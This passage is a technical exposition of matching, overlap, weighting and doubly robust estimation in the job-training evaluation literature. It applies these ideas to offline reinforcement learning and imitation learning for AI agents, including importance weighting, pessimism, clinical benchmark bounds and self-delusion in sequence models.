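Smith and Todd also used a more direct measure of bias, which Heckman and three co-authors had proposed in 1998. The usual check estimates the effect of training with a survey group and subtracts the experimental benchmark. The direct measure leaves the trainees out and matches the randomised controls to the survey group:

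bias = average earnings of the controls − average earnings of their matches

Neither group received the training, so a successful adjustment should bring the difference to zero, apart from chance. For the women in the programme, Calónico and Smith found a difference of −$4,237 between the controls and the broad PSID group before matching, and $984 afterwards. Matching removed most of the gap, but the remaining bias was larger than the programme's measured effect on women.

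The women's results also make it harder to draw a general rule from the men's. Regression with the same characteristics had left biases of less than $200, so for women the older method did better. Calónico and Smith also found smaller biases in their early-assignment sample of women than in one modelled on Dehejia and Wahba's, the reverse of the pattern for men. They had to loosen both sample definitions to get enough women, so the comparison with the men is not exact. They suggest that women's earnings fell less sharply before the programme, so that having earnings records for the right months mattered more than having many people with no earnings.

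Smith and Todd used another remedy, combining matching with difference in differences. This removes any difference between trainees and their matches that stays constant over time, such as living in a city with lower wages. A temporary dip in earnings can still distort the estimate.

### Dehejia's reply

Dehejia (2005), in *Practical propensity score matching*, replied that Smith and Todd had misapplied the method. They had taken the score equations that he and Wahba had developed for one sample and used them on others. With those equations, the trainees and survey men in the other samples still differed in the proportion who were black and, in some cases, in schooling or marital status. An analyst following the procedure would have noticed these differences and changed the equation.

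He chose a new equation for each combination of trainees and survey group, using only characteristics from before the programme. He then tested how stable the estimates were by applying the equations he had chosen for each sample to the other two.

| Sample | Trainees and controls | Experimental benchmark | Own equation (CPS, PSID) | Equations from other samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaLonde's men | 297 and 425 | $886 | $880, $863 | −$1,419 to $247 |
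| Dehejia and Wahba's men | 185 and 260 | $1,794 | $1,589, $1,869 | $1,283 to $1,991 |
| Early-assignment men | 108 and 142 | $2,717 | $2,705, $2,711 | −$77 to $1,494 |

(Other analyses put the early-assignment benchmark at $2,748.)

When each estimate uses its own equation, all six are close to the experimental results. The two for the early-assignment sample miss by $12 and $6, although their standard errors are about $1,400. But modest changes to the equation moved the estimates for two of the samples by more than $1,000 (last column). Dehejia accepted that a careful researcher would not rely on matching for those two. He considered this a strength of the method, because an analyst can detect the instability even without an experiment to check against. He also noted that he and Wahba had never claimed that matching always works.

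Dehejia is right that each sample needs its own score, and that an analyst should not stop if the two groups still differ. Smith and Todd used borrowed equations, so their results exaggerate how badly a competent analyst would do. But Dehejia's second test limits this defence. He considered many equations and, of those that balanced the groups reasonably well, kept the ten that fitted best. The estimates clustered around the benchmark for Dehejia and Wahba's sample, but they were about $1,000 too low for the early-assignment sample and were not close for LaLonde's either. Checking balance was therefore not enough to find the equations that gave the right answers, even in a sample with two years of past earnings.

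Stability is not a reliable guide either. Imbens and Xu applied a range of modern estimators to LaLonde's original men, after restricting the data to trainees and survey men who resembled each other. Most of the estimates fell within a fairly narrow range, and most were negative, although the experiment had found a gain of $886. Dehejia and Wahba could fairly object that this sample lacks the 1974 earnings data they had said were necessary. But Imbens and Xu also conclude that Dehejia and Wahba's men, paired with the CPS group, seem to reproduce the experimental result unusually well, and many later studies use this pairing to test new methods.

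Smith and Todd's central point therefore holds. Matching worked well for one group of men, but that is weak evidence that it would work for another group, even one from the same programme.

### Keeping only the trajectories that worked

Developers who train agents on logged behaviour also choose which records to include. Some of these choices resemble Dehejia and Wahba's, such as keeping only the trajectories of experienced staff, or only those that began with a certain type of request. Staff experience and request type are fixed before the person acts, so selecting on them changes which cases the agent learns about but does not by itself distort the comparison between actions in those cases.

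Selecting trajectories by how they ended is riskier. A developer might train only on tasks that people completed successfully, or only on the highest-scoring tenth of a log. In a single decision, cloning the successful cases gives the policy

π(a | h, success) = P(a | h) × P(success | h, a) / P(success | h)

The filter multiplies the frequency of each action by how often success followed it. This improves the policy if success is all that matters and the log records everything relevant. Suppose the log in the earlier server example did record severity. Staff restart the server in 90% of severe faults, and restarts account for 95.7% of recoveries from severe faults. For mild faults, the figures are 10% and 10.5%. An agent that clones only the recoveries would recover 69.6% of faults, slightly more than the staff's 68.75%.

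If the log omits severity, training only on the successes makes the agent worse. Restarts make up half of all cases but only 39.6% of recoveries, because staff used them mainly on the faults least likely to recover. An agent trained on the whole log recovers 63.75% of servers, while one trained only on the successes recovers 61.9%.

Filtering by score can also go wrong when nothing is hidden, because a high score may be due to luck. Suppose people can choose between a gamble, which pays 10 one time in ten and otherwise nothing, and a safe action that always pays 5. The gamble pays 1 on average. If people in the log chose each option half the time, 5% of the trajectories end with a return of 10, and all of them are gambles. A policy trained on the top 5% will always gamble and will earn 1 on average. Cloning the unfiltered log would earn 3 on average, and always choosing the safe action would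 earn 5.

The same thing happens to Decision Transformer and other models that are given a target score. In the training data, only gambles scored 10, so the model gambles when its target is 10. With a target of 5 it would always choose the safe action and do better, but a developer who doesn't already know which scores can be achieved reliably has no obvious reason to set the lower target.

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) showed that policies conditioned on a desired return can fail badly in this way in environments where chance affects the outcome, because the model treats a lucky result as one the action reliably produces. The paper's remedy is to group similar trajectories and train on each group's average return instead of each trajectory's own. In the example, the gambles would then have a value of 1 and the safe actions a value of 5. Averaging removes luck,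 but it would not help with the unrecorded severity of the server faults, since the average recovery rate after a restart is itself misleading.

Filtering is safer where chance plays little part, because a sequence of actions that succeeded once should succeed again from the same starting point. Chance may matter little in much routine computer work, such as filling in a form, but that is less likely in a sales call or a refund negotiation, where the outcome depends on how another person reacts.

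In the JumpStart experiments, cloning only the better trajectories did best on Atari games. This result does not isolate the effect of filtering, because the experiments compared different algorithms and did not separate skilful trajectories from lucky ones. A better test would train one algorithm on the same human log with and without filtering, then run both policies on tasks where chance affects the outcome.

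An agent also learns little about what its actions cause from a log that contains only successes. Every action in such a log leads to success, so a model trained on it to predict outcomes will predict success whatever the agent does. A developer who removes failures to get better demonstrations also removes the records that would have shown which actions to avoid.

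## Overlap: cases and actions the log rarely contains

Even an unfiltered log can lack the records an agent needs, because people rarely or never took some actions in some situations. Economists call this a lack of overlap. In the job-training data, for example, few men in the surveys resembled the trainees. The shortage is worse for an agent that carries out long tasks, because few people will have followed the same course of action from start to finish.

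### What overlap requires

To estimate the average effect on the treated, an analyst needs untreated cases of every kind that occurs among the treated. In terms of the propensity score, the condition is

e(X) = P(D = 1 | X) < 1

for all characteristics X found among the treated. If some kind of man appears only among the trainees, his score is 1 and the data contain nobody to compare him with. Estimating the effect for everyone, including the untreated, also requires e(X) > 0.

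Imbens and Xu distinguish overlap from balance. Two groups overlap if each kind of person is present in both, and they are balanced if each kind is also equally common in both. An analyst can correct a lack of balance by giving some people more weight, but this can't correct a lack of overlap, because one group has nobody of the missing kind to weight.

LaLonde's groups differed widely. Earnings in 1975 averaged about $3,000 for the trainees, $14,000 for the CPS men and $19,000 for the PSID men, and 17% of the trainees were married, compared with 71% of the CPS men and 87% of the PSID men. Different averages don't prove that overlap fails, since a large survey will include some unmarried men on low pay. But few survey men matched the trainees in every respect. When Imbens and Xu estimated each man's probability of being in the experiment from all his recorded characteristics, only four of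 the roughly 16,000 CPS men had a probability above 0.9.

LaLonde's regressions still produced estimates, because a straight line fitted mostly to men with steady jobs yields a prediction even for a man who earned nothing. That prediction depends on the relationship staying straight where the survey has almost no data.

### Trimming, weighting and doubly robust estimation

Trimming removes cases that have no counterpart in the other group. Dehejia and Wahba dropped survey men unlike any trainee. Other rules also drop trainees unlike any survey man, for instance by keeping only people with scores between 0.1 and 0.9.

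Dropping men from the CPS group loses little precision. The variance of a simple difference between two groups is proportional to 1/n₁ + 1/n₀, where n₁ and n₀ are the group sizes. With 185 trainees, cutting the CPS group from about 16,000 men to 185 raises the standard error by only about 40%. Dropping trainees matters more, because the estimate then describes only the trainees who remain.

Weighting keeps the cases but counts some more than others. For the average effect on the treated, each untreated case gets the weight

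w(X) = e(X) / (1 − e(X))

Suppose the log in the server example did record severity. Out of 1,000 faults, staff left 50 severe and 450 mild ones alone. They restart the server for 90% of severe faults and 10% of mild ones, so each severe fault left alone gets a weight of 0.9/0.1 = 9, and each mild one gets 0.1/0.9 = 1/9. After weighting, the 50 severe faults count as 450 and the 450 mild ones as 50, which matches the mix among the faults where staff restarted the server. The weighted recovery rate for the faults left alone is 27%, which gives the correct effect on the treated, 27.5 points.

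Those 50 faults carry 90% of the weight in the calculation. If staff had restarted 99% of severe faults, only five would be left to represent the other 495, and a single lucky recovery would move the estimate by about 18 points. One alternative counts each kind of case in proportion to e(X)(1 − e(X)), which is largest where both actions were equally common and zero where one of them never occurred. Like trimming, this changes which cases the estimate describes.

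Doubly robust methods combine weights with a model of outcomes. Let m(X) be the model's prediction of recovery without a restart. The estimated recovery rate of the restarted faults, had staff left them alone, is

average of m(X) over restarted faults + weighted average of Y − m(X) over the others

Suppose the model predicts 40% for severe faults when the truth is 20%, but is right about mild ones. The model alone gives 0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 90% = 45%. Among the faults left alone, its predictions for severe faults are 20 points too high, and those faults carry 90% of the weight, so the correction is −18 points and the result is again 27%. If the model is right but the weights are wrong, the errors Y − m(X) average zero for each type of fault, so the correction also averages zero. The method therefore gives the right answer in large samples if either the model or the weights are correct. This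 doesn't help when the log omits severity, because neither can then adjust for it.

### Estimates after trimming

Imbens and Xu applied these methods to Dehejia and Wahba's 185 trainees and the two broad survey groups. They dropped everyone whose estimated probability of being in the experiment exceeded 0.9 (for the CPS comparison) or 0.8 (for the PSID), then matched each remaining trainee with one survey man. This left 164 trainees in the CPS comparison but only 80 in the PSID comparison. They trimmed the experiment's own controls by the same rule to get a new benchmark for each sample.

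| Method | CPS, all | CPS, trimmed | PSID, all | PSID, trimmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental benchmark | $1,794 | $1,911 | $1,794 | $306 |
| Gap in 1978 earnings | −$8,498 | $1,484 | −$15,205 | −$1,505 |
| Regression | $1,066 | $1,751 | $4 | −$1,940 |
| Matching on characteristics | $1,729 | $2,138 | $2,255 | −$1,565 |
| Weighting | $1,224 | $1,398 | $665 | −$2,038 |
| Doubly robust | $1,550 | $1,440 | $1,512 | −$1,957 |

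With the CPS men, trimming alone brought the unadjusted gap within about $430 of the benchmark. Imbens and Xu tried nine methods of adjustment, whose estimates ranged from $1,023 to $1,729 before trimming and from $1,398 to $2,138 after. The spread was about the same, so trimming mattered most for the unadjusted comparison.

With the PSID men, trimming brought the nine estimates closer together, but they seem to be wrong. Before trimming, they ranged from $4 to $2,438. After trimming, they ranged from −$2,038 to −$1,429, while the experimental benchmark was $306. The samples are so small that the gap from the benchmark could be due to chance, although placebo tests also point to unrecorded differences between the groups. Without the experiment, an analyst would have had nine similar estimates, all implying that training reduced men's earnings by $1,400 or more.

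The PSID benchmark fell from $1,794 to $306 because trimming removed 105 trainees. If trimming removed a similar share of controls, those men must have gained roughly $2,900 on average. The figure is imprecise, but it suggests that the men with no counterparts in the survey may have benefited most.

Better overlap can't make up for missing information either. When Imbens and Xu repeated the exercise without data on the men's 1974 earnings and employment, the trimmed PSID estimates fell to between −$4,755 and −$3,523, compared with a benchmark of $1,480.

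### Right on average, wrong for individuals

An agent has to decide what to do in each case, so it needs the conditional effect

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

which is the average effect among cases with characteristics x. An estimate of the overall average can be right because errors in τ(x) cancel out. Suppose training raises earnings by $1,000 in each of two equally large groups, and an analyst estimates a gain of $5,000 for one and a loss of $3,000 for the other. The estimated average is correct, but a policy that trains only people expected to gain would turn half of them away and lose half the benefit.

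The survey data produced errors of this kind. Imbens and Xu estimated conditional effects with a causal forest, a machine-learning method for finding groups of people who respond differently. For men with the trainees' characteristics, the experimental data gave estimates between −$236 and $3,817. When the full CPS group replaced the experimental controls, the estimates ranged from −$5,667 to $7,102, although the doubly robust estimate of the average was within $250 of the benchmark. More than a quarter of the trainees now had negative estimates. An official who used these estimates to allocate training places would have turned those men away, even though none of the experimental estimates showed a loss of more than $236.

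Trimming helped considerably. In the trimmed CPS sample, the survey-based effects roughly agreed with the experimental ones, although their range was still almost twice as wide (−$2,877 to $5,758, compared with −$218 to $4,324). With the PSID men, the estimates ranged from −$8,422 to $4,870 before trimming and from −$5,088 to $1,571 afterwards.

Some of this spread is probably noise, since few men share any particular set of characteristics and the experimental estimates are uncertain too. But noise is also a problem for a policy, because choosing the action with the best estimate tends to select actions whose estimates are too high by chance. In the women's data, many modern methods also came close to the benchmark on average, but their conditional effects did not match the experiment. Reproducing an average effect is therefore weak evidence that an agent can learn from a dataset when to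 act.

### Why long tasks are harder

Evaluating a policy π from a log requires overlap, which means that in every situation where the agent might take an action, people sometimes took that action. If μ is the behaviour policy, μ(a | h) must be positive wherever π(a | h) is.

The most direct form of off-policy evaluation is importance weighting, which extends the weights above to whole trajectories. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, give the estimator in essentially this form:

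estimated value of π = (1/n) Σᵢ WᵢRᵢ

Wᵢ = Πₜ π(aₜ | hₜ) / μ(aₜ | hₜ)

Rᵢ is the total reward in trajectory i, and the product runs over all its steps. A trajectory that the agent would produce twice as often as people did counts double. The estimate is right on average if overlap and unconfoundedness hold. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) points out that the estimate is biased if people never took some of the agent's actions. If every action earns a reward of 100 but the agent chooses actions missing from the log 30% of the time, a one-step estimate averages 70.

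Importance weighting becomes unreliable on long tasks, even when overlap holds at every step. Suppose the agent always takes one particular action in each situation, and people take that action half the time. The probability that a 20-step logged trajectory matches all the agent's choices is 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. A matching trajectory gets a weight of about a million, and every other trajectory gets a weight of zero. In a log of a million trajectories, there is a 39% chance that none match, which would make the estimated value zero. Importance weighting works better for an agent that stays close to human behaviour. If people take the agent's action 95% of the time, 36% of 20-step trajectories match, but only 0.6% of 100-step trajectories do.

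The log can also make such an estimate look more reliable than it is. In an example from *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the variance of the weights is 2.8 for tasks of 4 steps, 256 for 16 steps and 5.8 billion for 64 steps. The true variance for 64 steps is about 80,000 times that for 32, but an estimate from 100,000 simulated trajectories is lower for 64 steps than for 32, because trajectories with enormous weights are so rare that none appear in the sample. *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (2026) reports weights too large for the computer to represent, and recommends treating any conclusions drawn when this happens with great scepticism.

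Whole trajectories need not match if the same situations keep recurring. Jiang and Xie give the example of an environment that never changes, where people choose between two actions at random. Any particular sequence of 20 actions is rare, but half of all steps show what each action does. Methods that use this fact estimate a value function, Q(s, a), which is the expected total reward after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. The log then has to cover the combinations of state and action that the agent will meet. One measure of coverage is

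C = max d_π(s, a) / d_log(s, a)

where d_π and d_log are the frequencies of each combination under the agent and in the log. If the agent spends 10% of its steps on a combination that makes up 0.1% of the log, C is at least 100. In Jiang and Xie's error bound, the data needed for a given accuracy grow in proportion to C. When C is infinite, according to Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, no method can reliably improve on the existing policy without further assumptions.

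This approach works only if the state includes everything that affects what happens next. That may be true of a simulated robot. In office work, the right next step may depend on an email from an hour ago, so the state has to include the history, and long histories rarely repeat. According to the survey for economists, the amount of data needed without a compact state generally still grows exponentially with the length of the task.

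Another option is to learn a simulator from the log. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) proposes training a model on the trajectories of some language-model agents and then running a different agent inside it. This avoids importance weights, but the simulator still has to predict the results of actions that may be rare in its training data.

### When actions are text

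Overlap is especially poor when the actions are pieces of writing, because almost every logged reply is unique. *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data* (Schweisthal, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) points out that even a system with some randomness tends to vary its replies only slightly, so the log contains few different approaches to the same situation.

Schweisthal and colleagues sort logged texts into a few categories, chosen to help predict the outcome and to occur in many contexts. The new policy picks a category from those that are common enough in the current context, then draws replies from the original system until one falls into that category. If 5% of replies do, this takes 20 draws on average. Schweisthal and colleagues prove that, under unconfoundedness, the improvement from choosing categories better is equally large for the replies themselves.

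A developer can easily sample from the original system if it is a chatbot. For a log of human replies, the developer would need a behaviour-cloned model to stand in for the people, and the guarantee would then depend on how well the model imitates them. Mouse clicks are easier to group, because clicks on different pixels of the same button usually do the same thing.

Developers can also estimate the overlap between logged texts and a new policy's texts. *OTROPE* (2026) represents each text as a point in a space where similar texts lie close together. It compares the distance from each of the new policy's texts to the nearest logged text with the distance to the nearest other text from the new policy. A ratio near 1 suggests good coverage. The ratio was 0.98 on Chatbot Arena, a collection of chatbot conversations. It was between 5.7 and 5.9 on another dataset, RewardBench 2, where the method's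 estimates were less accurate.

### Extrapolation error and pessimism

A behaviour-cloned agent mostly repeats common actions. An agent that tries to do better than people has to consider others, and may be drawn to the ones it knows least about. In Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning, training adjusts the value function towards

Q(s, a) = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state and γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards. The maximum is over all actions a′, including those that nobody took in s′. A neural network assigns values to those actions as well, by extrapolating from the data it has. Some of the values will be too high, and the maximum tends to select them.

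Suppose ten actions are each worth 5, and the errors in their estimated values follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 8.1 on average. The equation then passes this inflated value back to the previous step, where the estimate can be inflated again. An agent that could act would discover that the action is worth only 5 by trying it, which an agent that learns only from a log can't do. Researchers call the underlying mistake extrapolation error.

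The usual remedy is pessimism, which means judging an action by a cautious estimate of its value. Suppose one way of handling a complaint succeeded in 700 of 1,000 logged cases, and another in all four cases where staff tried it. The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 67% to 73% and 40% to 100%. A pessimistic agent compares the lower ends and chooses the well-tested method. Jiang and Xie show why this is a sensible rule. Let R(a) be an action's true value, L(a) its lower bound, a* the best action and â the one with the highest lower bound. If the bounds are valid,

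R(a*) − R(â) ≤ R(a*) − L(a*)

With pessimism, the possible loss depends only on how uncertain the value of the best action is, so poor data about the other actions does no harm. By a similar argument, the log for a longer task needs to cover only one good policy, whereas without pessimism it would have to cover every policy the agent might consider.

Most offline reinforcement learning methods are pessimistic in some way, according to *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025). For example, they may penalise actions outside the dataset or predict only a few steps ahead. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that adding a cautious policy, which selects more reliable actions during training, improves several existing algorithms.

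A pessimistic agent can miss a good action that people happened not to try. Ni and colleagues illustrate this with two slot machines and a log of plays on only one, which pays out half the time. With a large enough penalty for uncertainty, an agent plays the familiar machine forever, even if the other always pays. They instead train an agent across many possible worlds consistent with the log, so it learns to try the unknown machine briefly and then stay with the better one. On 33 benchmark datasets, an algorithm built on this idea performed about as well as the leading pessimistic methods, and it set new records on seven. Its advantage was greatest where the logged behaviour was poor. But the agent gains by experimenting after deployment, which may be acceptable for choosing headlines but not drug doses.

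Researchers also disagree about how much pessimism is best. Several have argued for as little as possible, because they think it prevents agents from generalising. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026), in *Generalization in offline RL*, reply that consistency matters more than the amount. If two situations call for the same action but the log covers one better, pessimism will lower their estimated values unequally, and the agent may fail to learn that they are alike. In tests with a simulated robot arm, strong pessimism did little damage when it lowered the values of equivalent positions equally, but otherwise performance in new positions fell as pessimism increased.

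Published results probably overstate how well these methods work with a log alone. Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, found that many papers chose their settings by running trained policies in the real test environment, often without reporting how many times. A company that can't safely test its agents would have to choose settings without such runs. Jackson, Berdica and colleagues also concluded that no existing method did well across all datasets.

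### Intervals for rarely given treatments

Testing a policy in a simulator built from a log doesn't solve the problem. ICU-Sepsis is a widely used benchmark that turns intensive-care records into a simulated patient with 713 possible states and 25 treatments. Its makers estimated a treatment's results only in states where doctors had given it more than 20 times, which covers about one in eight combinations of state and treatment. By default, any other treatment has the average effect of the well-documented ones in that state. The software also has an option that makes these treatments always fatal.

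In *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?*, Alif, Mustari and Afrin (2026) showed that this choice can decide which policy looks better, and proposed reporting a range for each policy. Death is the worst outcome, so the fatal rule always gives a lower limit. The averaging rule gives an upper limit if rarely given treatments are no better than the usual ones. Without that assumption, the upper limit comes from supposing that every patient who receives a rare treatment survives.

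The table gives survival rates for four policies. BCQ is one of the offline reinforcement learning methods in the JumpStart experiments.

| Policy | Patients given a rare treatment | Fatal rule | Averaging rule | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCQ, well-documented treatments only | 0% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| BCQ, all treatments | 13% | 71% | 80% | 84% |
| Doctors | 48% | 42% | 78% | 89% |
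| Random treatment | 99% | 1% | 78% | 100% |

The ranges show that the benchmark contains almost no information about a policy of choosing treatments at random, even though that policy looks as good as the doctors' own decisions under the averaging rule.

One policy is certain to beat another if its lower limit exceeds the other's upper limit. Alif and colleagues examined pairs of learned policies in which at least one policy sometimes used rare treatments. Without further assumptions, they could rank only 6.6% of these pairs. They could rank 46.3% if they assumed that rare treatments have no hidden benefit, but half of the added rankings failed if the treatments had even 9% of the largest benefit the data allowed. In a separate comparison of 19 policies, none was certain to beat the doctors, or even random treatment, without this assumption.

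They checked the method on a different sepsis simulator whose workings they knew exactly. When they used the true effects of the well-documented treatments, none of 152,237 rankings was wrong. When they estimated those effects from simulated records, about one in ten was wrong, because the ranges account for uncertainty about rare treatments but not for errors in the estimates for common ones. In one version of the test, hiding whether patients had diabetes raised the share of wrong rankings from 7.5% to 43.7%. Hiding blood glucose as well gave an error rate of 9.8%, so the harm depended on which information was missing, not just on how much.

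## Hidden reasons behind logged actions

The server log described earlier left out how severe each fault was, so more records of rare actions would not have fixed it. An agent trained on a log with such a gap can also misinterpret its own actions. Each logged action was evidence of what the person knew. An agent that copies the action without that knowledge may still treat its own action as evidence of the same thing, which is the self-delusion mentioned earlier.

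### The prize and the frog

In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) explain self-delusion with a small game. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other holds a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. An expert knows where the prize is and opens that box. The log records which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew beforehand.

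Write θ for the box with the prize and a for the box opened. Someone who watches the expert open box 1 can apply Bayes' rule. The expert opens box 1 with probability 1 if the prize is there and 0 if it is not, so

P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

The prize must be in box 1, and the observer can safely predict that the expert will find it.

Now suppose a sequence model trained on the log plays the game. Experts opened each box half the time, so the model picks one at random. If it then updates as the observer did, it assigns probability 1 to finding the prize, whichever box it picked, but it will find a frog half the time.

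The correct calculation treats the choice as an intervention. The model picks box 1 with probability ½ wherever the prize is, so its choice carries no information about θ:

P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = (½ × ½) / (½ × ½ + ½ × ½) = ½

P(prize | do(a = 1)) = 1 × ½ + 0 × ½ = ½

The same difference appears in any task where the agent acts and then observes a result o:

Conditioning on the action: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

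Intervening: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The factor P(a | θ) is the probability that the expert would have taken action a if θ were true. The calculation should include this factor only for actions the expert took. An agent can learn about θ from the results of its own actions, but the fact that it took them is not evidence about θ.

Ortega and colleagues note that standard reinforcement learning avoids this mistake because it treats the agent's actions as inputs from outside the model of the world. The mistake arises when a single model predicts both actions and observations, as sequence models do. Avoiding it also requires knowing the order of causes. If someone always put the prize in the chosen box after the agent chose, opening box 1 really would guarantee the prize. A log of experts finding prizes would look the same whether the prize was placed before or after the choice.

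### Five slot machines

In the box game, the mistake ends as soon as the box is open. In a longer task, the agent sees many results, which ought to correct the mistake. Ortega and colleagues tested this with five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time, and each of the others pays out 25% of the time. The expert knows which machine is best and plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%.

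Suppose the agent pulls machine 3 and wins nothing. A loss is three times as likely if machine 3 is not the best, so the odds on machine 3 against any other should fall to a third of what they were. But an agent that conditions on its own actions also counts the pull as evidence that machine 3 is the best, because the expert is six times as likely to pull a machine if it is the best. Multiplying the two factors gives 6 × ⅓ = 2, so the odds on machine 3 double after a loss. The agent's probability that machine 3 is the best rises from 20% to 33%, when it should fall to about 8%. Ten straight losses would raise the agent's probability to 99.6%.

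Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 pulls for each way of updating. When the agent conditioned on its own actions, it settled on a wrong machine in two of the three runs. In one of those runs, it pulled the same wrong machine 19 times and won five of its 20 pulls. When it treated its actions as interventions, it tried several machines and was mostly pulling the best one by the end of every run.

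Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, ran a similar problem for 2,000 pulls and varied the reliability of the expert and the feedback. In some settings the cloned agent eventually matched the expert. In others it kept repeating its first choice and was right in one run out of five, no better than chance. A small change in the reliability of either the expert or the feedback could switch the agent from one behaviour to the other.

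The arithmetic above suggests that once the agent has settled on a wrong machine, its confidence grows on average if it gives a pull more weight than the pull's result (here, a factor of 6 against 3), and otherwise shrinks. This fits another finding by Swamy and colleagues, that cloning worked across a wider range of settings when the expert made more mistakes. A careless expert's choices are weaker evidence about the best machine, so the clone gives its own choices less weight. Swamy and colleagues attribute the finding to overlap, since a careless expert's trajectories look more like those the agent will produce.

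An agent needs a memory of past steps to work out a hidden fact, but that memory also contains its own past actions. Swamy and colleagues studied two simulated running tasks in which a cloned agent lacked information about the target speed. The agent performed worse when given the last five steps than when given only the current one.

### Generated text as evidence

A language model can make the same error. People who write on the web know things their readers don't, so a model trained to predict their text learns, correctly, that a definite statement is evidence that the writer had grounds for it. When the model writes a statement itself, that statement joins its context and influences what it writes next just as a person's statement would.

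Ortega and colleagues describe a short exchange in which a user supplies the words x₁ and x₃ and the model supplies x₂. The model should draw the next word from P(x₄ | x₁, do(x₂), x₃), but training on human text teaches it P(x₄ | x₁, x₂, x₃). These distributions can differ widely if the model's context reveals little about what the writer knew.

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that is unsure who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". The guess is now part of the text. People who name an author in writing have usually checked, so the model may treat Maxwell's authorship as settled and build on it.

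The researchers measured the effect with a simulated padlock that has 15 switches. Ten need the same setting in every game, and the other five need a new random setting each time. The experts in the training games knew the whole code. A small model trained on these games learned the ten fixed settings. It could not know the other five, but it had learned that the lock opens after an expert finishes flipping switches. The researchers scored the gap between the model's predicted chance of success and the true chance at 1.39.

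Douglas and colleagues then trained the model further on its own attempts, with the failures labelled as failures. The gap fell to 0.18, but the success rate rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%. The extra training had corrected the model's predictions, but the model still did not have the missing part of the code. The expert games were still useful, because a model trained only on random attempts succeeded 0.05% of the time.

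The labels on the new training data matter. Ortega and colleagues warn that if a model's text is simply added to the next web corpus, training on it will confirm the model's errors. In the padlock game, by contrast, the new data also recorded whether each attempt had worked. Douglas and colleagues expect methods that train assistants on feedback about their own answers to reduce self-delusion, though their experiments covered only simple games.

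A log can hide how skilled people were as well as what they knew. Douglas and colleagues illustrate this with a card game in which a player picks a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and everything else loses. Players who choose at random win a quarter of the games they start with a diamond and half of those they start with a heart. Two-thirds of winning games therefore start with a heart, and a model that imitates winners starts with a heart equally often. The model's forecast that a diamond start wins a quarter of the time is correct for the players in the log but wrong for the model, which would always follow a diamond with two more and win.

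Repeatedly training the model on its own winning games also fixes this. The share that start with a diamond rises from a third to a half, then to two-thirds and four-fifths. Douglas and colleagues prove that in tasks with a fixed length and a win-or-lose result, this process leads to an optimal policy if the model initially gives every action some probability. In their test on noughts and crosses against a random opponent, two rounds of retraining raised a model's average score when moving first from 0.71 to 0.83, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half.

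### Why more demonstrations do not help

More data of the same kind would not fix any of these failures. In the box game's log, whoever opens a box finds a prize, and the model has learned exactly that. The log never shows anyone finding a frog, and a million more games by the same expert wouldn't either.

Ortega and colleagues have a training method that works, but it needs a live expert. The agent chooses an action, and the task continues from that action. The expert, who knows θ, says what they would have done. The agent's penalty depends on how much probability it gave the expert's answer. Over many games, it learns how experts act in situations that its own choices produced.

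A recorded game can't continue from an action the expert didn't take. Suppose the expert opened box 1 and found the prize, but the agent in training chooses box 2. The recording doesn't show what the agent would have found there. The developer could switch to a recording in which someone opened box 2, but in that game the prize was in box 2, so the hidden fact has changed along with the action. This happens even if the log contains every possible sequence. In 2021 Ortega and colleagues therefore left open how to train such an agent from demonstrations alone, and said that a solution would need assumptions about the hidden variables.

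*Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) gave a partial answer. An expert at the slot machines sometimes pulls even the bad ones, so a long enough recording shows how often each machine pays and which is best. More generally, the method estimates from each recording how the world responded to actions and how the expert behaved. A new agent compares the results of its own actions with the responses in each recording, without counting its choice of actions as evidence, and imitates the experts whose worlds fit best.

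Vuorio and colleagues prove that this recovers the right policy from infinitely many recordings of infinite length, provided that the hidden fact stays the same throughout each recording and every combination of situation and action keeps recurring in it. The box game fails the recurrence condition because each recording shows only one box. Any task in which the experts never make the mistakes that would reveal what they knew also fails it. The researchers call these assumptions strong, and their practical version instead lets the agent explore the environment during training. It clearly outperformed ordinary cloning in three simulated control tasks. In one, landing a spacecraft, only the expert knew which of two controls fired the left engine and which fired the right.

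Swamy and colleagues show that an agent trained on the consequences of its own actions can match the expert's average performance in the long run if those consequences eventually reveal the hidden fact and early mistakes can be corrected. Their guarantee for cloning from a fixed log is much weaker, because its bound on the loss adds up all the errors made along the way. They also prove that the loss is that large in some tasks.

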